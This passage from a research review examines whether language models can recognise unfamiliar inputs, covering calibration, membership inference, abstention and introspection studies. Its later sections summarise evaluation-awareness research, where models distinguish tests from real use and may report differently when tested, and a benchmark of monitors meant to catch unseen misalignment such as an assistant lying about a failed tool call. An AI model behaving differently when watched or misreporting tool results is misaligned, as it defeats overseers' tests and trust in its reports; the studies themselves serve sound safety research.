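P(style) is the same for every label, so it cancels out when an ideal classifier calculates the probability of each label. An unusual style therefore doesn't change the classifier's confidence. A language model's predictions, however, depend on style and content together.

The classifier's confidence on the business reviews was also justified, since it labelled 94.4% of them correctly, compared with 93.8% of the film sentences. A well-calibrated model could therefore state high confidence in its answer and still flag the input as unfamiliar. The researchers used small models and read numbers from them instead of asking them questions, but the same logic applies to self-reports, so a developer has to ask about confidence and familiarity separately.

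### Unfamiliar, difficult, unknown or unanswerable

People tend to confuse unfamiliarity with three other properties. A question is difficult if a model often gets it wrong even with the relevant facts. It exposes ignorance if the model lacks a fact that someone else has, and it is unanswerable if no correct answer exists. The following cases show how these four properties differ.

| Input | What is new about it | What stands in the way of an answer | A useful reply |
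|---|---|---|---|
| A graduate physics exam question | Very little | Difficulty | An answer with an honest confidence |
| A famous puzzle with one detail changed | One detail | The pull of the usual answer | A note of the change and a fresh solution |
| An event after training ended | The fact, but not the topic | Ignorance | "This may have happened after my training" |
| A date of birth for an invented person | The name, but not the type of question | No answer exists | "I don't recognise this name" |

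A model could reply "30% sure" in all four cases, and the user wouldn't know whether to check the working, look up the news or doubt that the person exists.

Exam questions are common on the web and in later training, so a model that flags one as unfamiliar because it is hard is treating difficulty as unfamiliarity.

The altered puzzle is the reverse. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for only one of them at a time. In the altered version, the boat has room for all three, so one trip is enough. But nearly every word matches the original, and a model may respond with the usual seven crossings.

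The closest evidence on such cases is discouraging. On film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the verdict, Arora and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.54 for predictability and 0.64 for classifier confidence. Even a detector trained on labelled examples of both kinds reached only 0.78.

A model that can estimate when its training ended can flag a later event if the input gives the event's date. But a question about "the latest Summer Olympics" contains no unfamiliar wording, even if those Games took place after the cutoff.

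An invented person is hard to tell from a real but obscure one, because the model may recognise neither name. The training data doesn't distinguish the two, so "I don't recognise this name" is a better report than "this person doesn't exist". An invention can also become familiar to a model, as the made-up disease bixonimania did.

### Why flags are hard to check

Checking a flag directly requires public training data. Shi and colleagues identify only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 as giving complete access to the data from all three training stages, from pretraining to the final training on conversations and tasks.

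For other models, researchers try to infer from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. Most methods for this, called membership inference, look for texts to which the model gives unusually high token probabilities. Some early successes can be explained more simply by differences between the texts themselves. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a popular test that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the included texts and articles from after 2023 as the excluded ones. Other researchers showed that writing had changed enough between the two periods for a program that only counted words, with no access to any language model, to identify 94.7% of the included articles while misclassifying 5% of the excluded ones.

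To remove this difference, Wang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of the models partway through training. When each copy was saved, the texts already used and the texts still to come were alike on average. Six standard methods for telling them apart had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51, and none was significantly better than chance. Shi and colleagues matched included and excluded texts for vocabulary and, where they could, for quality and date. The best of their 18 methods averaged 0.68, and curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other material.

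Poor scores could mean that training on a text leaves no trace, or that the methods miss the trace. To distinguish these possibilities, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated one stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and replaced part of the training data with one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They then compared the resulting model with the developer's version, which was trained on the original data.

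Among 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the document inserted into the training data gained more probability than its excluded partner 85% of the time, so a single exposure does affect the probability a model assigns to a document. Without the comparison model, however, the best method for telling inserted documents from excluded ones reached an AUROC of only 0.57. Even with the comparison model, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the excluded documents identified just 3.8% of the inserted ones.

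Documents the model never saw also became more predictable. For research papers, this general gain was 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log probability), and inserting a paper into the training data added only 0.023 more. The model had trained on many other papers, which probably made all papers more predictable. This fits a definition of familiarity based on the kind of document, but it means that a document can look familiar without having been in the training data.

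Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies of sentences from six novels in the pretraining data of OLMo 2 and Pythia, and checked whether the model family trained on more copies of a sentence also predicted it better. The rank correlation between extra copies and surprisal, a measure of how improbable a sentence is under the model, was about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation. Clear signs of exposure appeared only above roughly 1,000 copies, and sentences copied that often are famous, so they may be predictable for other reasons.

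Nik Khah also replaced one word in each of 92 sentences with a near-synonym. The models preferred the original in over 90% of pairs, but the preference was about as strong for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred. They apparently preferred the original because its word was better chosen, not because they remembered the sentence.

A model's ability to finish a passage when given the start doesn't prove that the passage was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-duplicates in the remaining data, some overlapped with shorter passages that remained, and others followed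 simple patterns such as counting. Stricter deletion cut the figure to about 1%, but no single rule for how much overlap counts as "in the training data" worked well for every passage.

Testers can avoid some of this trouble by using extreme cases, such as names they have just invented and names that appear a million times in an open dataset. For inputs between those extremes, whether a model is right to call an input unfamiliar depends partly on how the tester defines "unfamiliar".

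### What a model could base a flag on

Training changes a model's weights but does not give it a list of documents to consult or a count of how often each name appeared. When a model outputs "that wasn't in my training data", the statement is an inference, even if it sounds as though the model has checked a record.

A model may have several clues that an input is unlike its training data. It predicts each next token as it processes the input, so its activations could carry information about how surprising the input is. It may also recognise names, as Brzezinka's work on familiarity suggests. Neither signal necessarily affects what the model says. Other clues are visible to any reader, such as a recent date, a strange format or a name that looks like nonsense syllables.

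A text can be easy to predict and still be unlike the training data. When Arora and colleagues tested the predictability detector on texts with the phrase "and true is true" added five times, its AUROC was 0.20, far worse than chance. The repetition was easy to predict, so the detector rated these texts as more normal than the ordinary ones.

The operator's scope is different because the operator's instructions are usually part of the input. Both a model and a tester can compare a request, such as one for a meal voucher, directly with those instructions.

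### From single flags to drift

Distributional drift is a change over time in the mix of inputs a deployed model receives. A model with fixed weights and no memory across conversations can't observe it, because it has no earlier inputs to compare with current ones. Someone else has to collect and count the inputs the model flags as unfamiliar.

Weak flags can still be useful in bulk. Suppose a model flags 30% of unfamiliar inputs and, by mistake, 5% of familiar ones. If u is the share of unfamiliar inputs, then

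flag rate = 0.30u + 0.05(1 − u)

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Flag rate | Share of flags that are right | Expected flags in 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.5% | 11% | 27.5 |
| 20% | 10% | 60% | 50 |

At the 2% level, about eight out of nine flags are false alarms, so acting on each one would waste a lot of time. But the rise from 27.5 to 50 flags is easy to notice. If the old rate is known, the standard error (the typical chance variation in the count at that rate) is √(500 × 0.055 × 0.945), or about 5.1 flags, and the increase of 22.5 is 4.4 times as large. If the developer had estimated the old rate from only 500 earlier inputs, the increase would be about 2.7 standard errors, which is still noticeable but less decisive.

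Banaei and colleagues saw a similar benefit from pooling. They could rarely identify a single inserted document, but with 13 matched pairs they had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used in training.

The drift calculation assumes that inputs are independent and that the 30% and 5% rates stay fixed. If the share of unfamiliar inputs stayed at 2% but false alarms rose to 9.6%, perhaps because the operator reworded the instructions, the flag rate would also be 10%. The calculation would miss real drift if all the additional unfamiliar inputs were altered puzzles that the model flagged only 5% of the time, because the flag rate would stay at 5.5%. Collecting more inputs would not correct either mistake. A developer can guard against both by regularly sending the model test inputs already known to be familiar or unfamiliar and remeasuring the two rates.

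### Why calibration can fail when inputs change

Drift can also worsen a model's calibration without any change in the model. Suppose a model states 89% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of familiar questions and 40% of unfamiliar ones right. If 2% of questions are unfamiliar, its accuracy is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 40% = 89%, so it is perfectly calibrated. If that share rises to 20%, its accuracy falls to 80%, and it is overconfident by nine points.

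Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a percentage. It guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. To use it on multiple-choice questions, a developer could take 99 questions with known answers and score each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. For a 90% guarantee, the 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set for a new question includes every option to which the model gives at least 20%.

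The guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Statisticians call the underlying assumption exchangeability. The guarantee does not require the model to be good or calibrated, but it fails if the new questions are of a different kind, because their scores may exceed the threshold much more often.

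In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 16 open models, including older ones such as Llama 2. They set the threshold on one of 17 subjects and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Every model fell well below the promised 90% on some pairs, and several fell below 90% on more than half of them, though not always by much.

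The remedy gives more weight to the known questions that most resemble the new ones. It brought the results closer to 90% where the standard method had fallen short, but made the sets somewhat larger. The method needs a batch of new questions, though not their answers, so it can't be used to judge a single strange input on its own. It also works best when similar questions produce similar scores. An altered puzzle can break that pattern because the model may get it wrong even though it closely resembles questions the model gets right.

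## Whether models can flag unfamiliar inputs when asked

Few researchers have asked models directly whether an input is unlike their training data, probably because they can rarely check the answer. Most of the evidence comes from substitutes, such as questions nobody can answer, facts from after training ended, requests outside a given list, and transcripts of tests. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another, because each involves a different kind of unfamiliarity, and some involve hardly any.

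### Questions without an answer

For an early study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 1,032 questions that three people agreed were unanswerable, such as "Are we alone in the universe?", and 2,337 similar questions answerable from Wikipedia. A program compared each model's replies with a list of sentences expressing uncertainty and counted any close match as an admission of doubt.

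They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of doubtful replies that were about unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that received a doubtful reply.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.9%. For comparison, a model that expressed doubt about every question in the full set would have 100% recall and 31% precision, for an F1 of 47%.

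This tests unanswerability more than unfamiliarity, since people have written a great deal about whether we are alone in the universe. The scoring also counts honest doubt about an answerable question as a mistake, even though GPT-4 answered only 43% of those questions correctly and so had good reason to doubt many of its answers.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger test. It combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, some with missing details and some whose answers had changed since training. In one, a person asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A model could pass by saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem.

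Abstention results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Another model classified each reply as abstaining or not, and its labels matched people's on 88% of a checked sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science, the subjects their reasoning training had covered. The researchers made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but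 its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

A separate comparison followed the Tülu 3 models through their stages of training. Training on demonstrations and preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced abstention. This fits the earlier finding that rewarding only correctness gives a model no incentive to express uncertainty.

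The *AbstentionBench* questions whose answers have changed come closest to testing unfamiliarity. Models that answered more of the answerable questions correctly tended to abstain less on these questions when they should have. As with the question about the latest Summer Olympics, the wording of these questions doesn't indicate that a model's answer is out of date.

A model may detect a problem and still not flag it. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

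### Facts from after training

The closest thing to a direct test asks models whether they know facts from particular dates. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with financial forecasting in mind. If a model has already learned how a share price moved in 2023, its "prediction" of that price is not evidence of forecasting skill. The paper examines whether a model's own statements can identify such cases.

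The dataset contains 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. One question asks for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. In a second version, each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess after "I do not know this value". The model therefore has to choose an answer and say whether it knows the value in a single choice.

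A model can get some answers right without knowing the fact. Inflation often barely changes from one month to the next, and the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, and gave rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. This left 1,340 facts, for which guesses would be right about 27% of the time.

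GPT-5 answered 76% of these facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. When it said it didn't know a fact, it was still right 61% of the time. Guessing explains only part of the gap. If GPT-5 had guessed at random whenever it didn't know a fact, it would have needed to know roughly 67% of the facts to get 76% right.

The claims may be more reasonable than they look. The options differ by about one typical monthly change, so someone with a rough memory of inflation in 2023 could choose the right one and honestly say they didn't know the exact value. The phrase "I know" also doesn't specify how certain the model must be. Asking for a percentage would have shown whether GPT-5 was hiding its knowledge or applying a strict standard.

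Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. It claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021. Its developer gives December 2023 as the end of its training data, so text from after mid-2021 may have been in the data without leaving much usable knowledge of these facts. A model can therefore be right to answer yes to "Was this in your training data?" and no to "Do you know this?"

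Instructions also changed how often GPT-5 claimed to know an outcome. When Qian and colleagues told it to assume that the date was the end of the month before each fact, the rate fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 was arguably just following the instruction to answer as it would have on that date. But a developer could also make a model admit ignorance far more often by telling it to be modest, without changing its knowledge.

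Asking a model when its knowledge ends is not a reliable alternative. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), models may give a date that is too early and still make up events from long after their training. Some models also appear to have several partial cutoffs, perhaps because different stages of training used text from different periods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the cutoff its developer states. A model that has learned to repeat that date could deny knowing about an event covered in its training data.

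### Requests outside a list

Companies that build chatbots often need to recognise requests the chatbot can't handle. As with the airline's booking assistant, the prompt includes the standard to compare requests against.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, gave ChatGPT a list of intents (types of request, such as transferring money) and told it to reply "unknown" to anything else. They used one dataset with 77 banking intents and another with 150 intents across ten subjects. In each test they listed a quarter, half or three-quarters of the intents and treated the rest as out of scope. The table compares ChatGPT with UniNL, a smaller model trained on examples of the listed intents.

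| Intents listed | ChatGPT, banking | UniNL, banking | ChatGPT, ten subjects | UniNL, ten subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 93% | 58% | 77% |
| 50% | 22% | 78% | 37% | 80% |
| 75% | 16% | 86% | 33% | 84% |

Each cell shows the share of out-of-scope requests that the system flagged. ChatGPT often assigned these requests to a listed intent instead, more so as the list grew. A longer list gives more chances of a near match, especially in banking, where a question about a balance can closely resemble one about a transfer.

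The comparison favours UniNL because ChatGPT received no examples. In a further test, giving ChatGPT five examples of each intent raised its detection rate from 73% to 89% when five intents were listed, close to UniNL's 91%. With 40 intents, five examples of each raised ChatGPT's rate only from 32% to 33%, while UniNL's rate was 77%. These figures probably understate what current models can do, because this version of ChatGPT is very old and newer models are much better at following long instructions.

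Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) also found prompted models weak at this task. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, they tested three open models on group conversations from television shows. The models' F1 scores for out-of-scope remarks were 12%, 35% and 39%. BERT, a much smaller model trained on ten examples of each intent, scored 49%, and people scored 63%. But BERT identified only about 11% of the in-scope remarks correctly, compared with 32% to 41% for the prompted models. It may have caught more out-of-scope remarks partly by flagging too many remarks.

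Kim, Lee and Hwang (2025) ran a similar test with images in *Reflexive Guidance*. They showed models photographs with a list of classes from a standard image collection, plus "none of these classes", and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 for each option. A photograph counted as unfamiliar if its true class was missing from the list, even if the model had trained on thousands of similar pictures. The researchers used this definition because the models' training data was too large and varied for the usual one.

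The score for how well a photograph fitted the list was the highest confidence in any listed class, after rescaling. AUROC measures how well this score distinguishes photographs of listed classes from other photographs. The table gives results for one set of outside photographs that resemble the listed classes, one set that is clearly different, and all five sets together.

| Model | Usable replies | Similar images | Different images | All outside images |
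|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 92% | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| InternVL2-76B | 97% | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 72% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best models could tell when an image was clearly outside the list but had more trouble with close cases. The scores cover only replies in the required format, so they leave out a fifth of Claude's. The images for the excluded replies may have been harder than the rest.

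Even scores with a good AUROC could be hard to use in practice. To accept 95% of the photographs from listed classes, a developer using InternVL2-76B's scores would have had to accept all the clearly different ones too. The model probably gave the same score to many images of both kinds, so no threshold could separate them at that acceptance rate.

Kim and colleagues found that models tended to avoid answers outside the categories in the prompt. They then asked each model to suggest classes similar to the image and classes very different from it, and added these to the list as extra wrong options. This improved detection of unfamiliar images in the models tested, including GPT-4o. An explicit "none of these" option was apparently not enough to make a model consider what else the image might show.

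### Asking for a novelty score

In a small informal study, nine models released up to late 2025 rated the novelty of problems on a scale from 1 to 100. The problems included five easy ones, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", five difficult science questions, and three new variations on existing games and puzzles, including a version of Battleship. The models generally rated the three new variations somewhat higher than the other problems.

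The difficult science questions were a sensible control, because if the models had mistaken difficulty for novelty, they would probably have rated these questions at least as novel as the variants. The tester had also noticed that models would confidently describe a best strategy for a new game that they played badly. A model may therefore rate a problem as fairly novel and still attempt it without showing caution.

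But the prompt mixed novelty with interest. Models had to rate how far each problem was from all existing human knowledge, on a scale from 1 ("mundane, boring") to 100 ("extremely interesting, novel"). A dull but entirely new fact would have no clear place on this scale. Each model rated each problem ten times, for a total of over 1,000 ratings, but only three of the problems were new. Nobody checked those three against any model's training data, and their wording may have made it obvious that they were variants.

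Novelty can also mean being new to reviewers rather than being far from a model's training data. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a study of how unstable models' judgements of novelty are, gives models two research ideas. Some of its prompts ask which idea conference reviewers judged novel, and another asks only which one is novel. A model could correctly say that reviewers would find an idea new even if the paper presenting it was in the model's training data.

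Another approach is to teach a system some concepts and see whether it can tell them from concepts it wasn't taught. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, added a separate memory to models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. When a user explains something new, the system stores the explanation in this memory without changing the model's weights. A detector then measures how closely each question matches anything in the memory.

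Mouchon drew 15 taught concepts and 15 untaught ones from a mixture of people, places, technical items and invented terms, and repeated this eight times. He compared three ways of telling the two groups apart:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Detector that searches the memory | 0.966 |
| Model's stated confidence that it knows the answer | 0.618 |
| Probability the model gives to "yes, I know" over "no" | 0.292 |

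The comparison is very uneven because the detector had access to the store of taught facts, which is almost the same as having the answers. The model's weights held no record of the lessons, so unless the prompt included the stored explanation, the model had no information about which unfamiliar concepts the system had learned. The model may also have learned about some of the untaught people and places in pretraining, in which case claiming to know them would have been correct.

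Mouchon attributes the lowest score to the model claiming to know invented concepts as confidently as real ones, but equal confidence would give an AUROC of about 0.5. A score of 0.292 means that the model usually gave a higher probability of "yes" to the untaught concept, so something else about the two groups must have influenced the score. The experiment is good evidence that a system can keep track of what users have taught it, but weak evidence about whether a model can recognise what was in its own training.

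### Telling a test from real use

A model may also be able to recognise what kind of situation an input comes from. The closest large-scale evidence comes from research on evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acted as an agent, for example by using tools.

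Li and colleagues updated the test with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models read a transcript and answered up to five closed questions about it. Some questions mentioned tests directly, while others asked about clues, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The transcript's score was the share of answers that suggested it came from an evaluation.

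AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. So models can sort inputs by origin much better than chance when asked, and this ability seems to be improving.

The result also depended on the questions. Needham and colleagues had chosen a set that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used it for every model. When Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model, AUROC rose by as much as 0.08. For GPT-5.4, the original set did about as well as the new one. A poor result from one set of questions may therefore underestimate what a model can recognise.

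The transcripts contained misleading clues too. Every model judged real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those with other models. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, when it should have explained none. Replacing the last few messages with new ones didn't remove the effect. A model can apparently do fairly well on this task by noticing writing style.

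Recognising a test also differs from recognising unfamiliar input. Well-known test questions appear all over the web, so a model might identify a test because it is familiar. A real but unusual request could be much further from its training data. The models judged finished transcripts, but a useful warning has to come before the model acts. A model that can recognise tests may report differently during tests than in ordinary use.

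### Detectors that don't ask the model

Developers can calculate how unusual an input is instead of asking the model. Two common methods use perplexity and distance between activations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the natural logarithms of the token probabilities average −2, the perplexity is e², or about 7.4, roughly as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time.

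The other method records activations on familiar texts and measures how far a new text's activations are from those. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the activations normally vary. Suppose one activation averages 10 on familiar texts and typically varies by 2. A new value of 16 is 6 above the average, or three times the typical variation. The same value would be less unusual if the activation typically varied by 5.

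*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested such distances in the original LLaMA models, without further training. The distances separated film reviews from unrelated kinds of text almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99. For banking requests of a type missing from the reference examples, the AUROC was 0.90 for the smallest model and 0.95 for the largest. Scores based on the probabilities of the listed classes did worse, at 0.72 and 0.82. Even these old models carried quite a lot of information about whether a request resembled a set of examples, but the researchers needed those examples and access to the models' activations to extract it.

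In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) wanted to catch bad behaviour that was absent from safety classifiers' training data, such as an assistant lying about a failed tool call. To make sure it was absent, they trained their own classifiers on conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark is called MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

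They combined the classifier's score with measures of how unusual a conversation was, and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. They also asked a model how certain it was whether a conversation was aligned, meaning consistent with a set of written principles. To check for false alarms, they translated safe conversations into Swahili, which made them unlike the training conversations.

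| Monitor | Failures caught, average | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With activation distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With perplexity and activation distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With the model's stated certainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |

Asking the model helped a little, but less than either calculation. The model's stated certainty alone caught only 10.3% of the failures. Feng and colleagues asked about certainty rather than novelty, so this is not a fair test of whether models can report unfamiliarity. A model could report high certainty that a polite conversation in Swahili was harmless and still report, if asked, that it was unlike the others.

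The activation detector, by contrast, correctly flagged the Swahili conversations as unusual, but its flags were useless as a sign of harm. Adding just 20 safe Swahili examples to its reference set cut the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering the share of failures caught. A developer can update a detector this way after reviewing what it flags. All of the methods caught less than 20% of the lies about tools and the insecure computer code.

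### An experiment that would test the question directly

A better experiment would start with OLMo 2 or OLMo 3, whose complete training data is public. Researchers may still disagree about whether an ordinary text counts as familiar, so controlling part of the training would also help.

Researchers could invent 500 pairs of drugs, write documents about all of them, and flip a coin to decide which drug in each pair to include in a further round of training. The coin flip would make odd-looking names about equally common among the included and excluded drugs. Banaei and colleagues used a similar method with real documents. Since one document often has only a slight effect on a model, researchers should vary the number of documents about each included drug, perhaps from one to 1,000.

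When researchers ask a model whether an input is unfamiliar, they should specify what to compare it with. For example, they could ask, "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that your training data included documents about this drug?" They should ask separately how confident the model is in its answer to a question about the drug.

Familiar and unfamiliar questions need to be equally difficult. Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar questions and 40% of unfamiliar ones right, and flags exactly the questions it gets wrong. If each unfamiliar question is paired with each familiar one, only the unfamiliar question is flagged in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs. Both or neither are flagged in another 42%, and these ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. The model would appear to detect unfamiliar questions when it had only detected its own mistakes. If it got 60% of each group right, the same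 behaviour would give an AUROC of 0.5.

Researchers could equalise difficulty by putting a short description of each drug in the prompt and asking a question that the description answers. The model should then get nearly all the questions right for both groups of drugs, and the groups would differ only in the model's earlier exposure to them. Researchers could check that difficulty was equal by comparing accuracy on the two groups before looking at the flags.

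AUROC would measure how well the flags separated the included drugs from the excluded ones. With only 15 drugs in each group, a model that answered at random would typically score about 0.11 above or below 0.5. With 500 in each, the typical difference would be about 0.02, so the test could detect a weak ability. The researchers should also report how many included drugs the model wrongly flags at a chosen threshold, since InternVL2-76B's results show that AUROC alone can mislead.

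A copy of the model without the extra training should score about 0.5. A higher score would mean that the documents or names contained some clue that the coin flip had failed to balance. Comparing the trained model's replies with its perplexity and activation distance would show whether it had information that the replies left out. The researchers should also try several wordings of the question and choose the best on a separate set of drugs, as Li and colleagues did with transcripts.

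Invented drugs would test only whether a model recognises names and facts. A second part of the test could use whole tasks, including new games and familiar puzzles with one detail changed. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measures how far a text's meaning is from the pretraining data, which is one way to grade how unfamiliar each task is. Its scores agreed with a person's judgement of which of two answers was more novel or creative in 83% of 149 cases. An altered puzzle would probably still score as familiar, so researchers would have to label those puzzles by hand.

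They should also include ordinary requests about the excluded drugs, because a model that flags a drug as unfamiliar when asked might still describe it confidently to a patient.

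## Whether the report comes from the model's own internal state

When a model gives 30% confidence in an answer about seliciclib, the figure may reflect the model's own internal state, or only the difficulty of questions about obscure cancer drugs. A pharmacist who had never used the model could judge that difficulty too, and so could another model. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, a method that judged only the difficulty of each question still earned good scores.

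A model's report counts as introspection in the strict sense only if it is accurate, the model's own internal state causes it, and an outsider could not work it out equally well. This matters to a developer checking on training, because a report that anyone could make describes the question rather than the model. It would also be wrong on questions where this model differs from others, for example where it has learned something false.

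To test the rival explanation, researchers have one model predict something about itself and a second model predict the same thing about the first, then compare their accuracy. If the first model does better, it may have information that the second lacks. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how good the second model is at making such predictions.

### Training a model to predict what it knows

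Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022 with P(IK), a model's advance estimate of its chance of answering a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", which pushed the prediction towards two-thirds.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports disappointing early experiments in which the model wrote its prediction as a percentage. The paper instead uses an extra output attached to the model, which directly gives P(IK), the predicted probability that the model knows the answer to a question. P(IK) is not quite a self-report, because it doesn't pass through the model's words.

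The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model could answer from those it couldn't. The second column of figures comes from training on the first four kinds of task.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
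| School maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia helped with every other task, but calibration got worse. On the stories, the model trained only on trivia gave consistently low predictions, and its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, count this kind of transfer as evidence of introspection, because the features that mark a hard trivia question are unlikely to mark a hard question of a very different kind. This argument is reasonable for programming but less convincing for arithmetic, where transfer was best, since anyone can see that 7,781 minus 5,071 is harder than 36 plus 32.

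P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the figure rose to 78%. So P(IK) depends on more than how obscure the question is, but an outsider who could see the article would have raised their estimate too.

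Kadavath and colleagues tested the rival explanation more directly using two models that were about equally capable but pretrained on different text. They looked only at trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

| | Questions only the first model got right | Questions only the second model got right |
|---|---|---|
| First model's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Second model's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

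Each model gave higher P(IK) predictions for the questions it could answer itself, by 5.5 points for the first model and 6.8 for the second. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher predictions for the same group of questions. P(IK) evidently reflects something specific to the model, though not very much.

A model's success at predicting what it knows could have come from its training records. Each model had trained on a list of its own right and wrong answers, from which it could have learned, for example, that it was weak on opera. Another model could learn this from the same list, so the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. The two models were equally good at predicting what the first model knew, with an AUROC of 0.863. The second model was slightly better than the first at predicting what the second model knew (0.872 against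 0.846).

### Predicting one's own answers

Confidence is awkward to test in this way, because whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model. Binder and colleagues chose facts that depend on the model alone. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The model had to reply without first working through the problem in writing.

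Before any special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same kind of examples of that model's behaviour. The test used new sets of prompts, but the models had to predict the same properties as in training, such as the second character.

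| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

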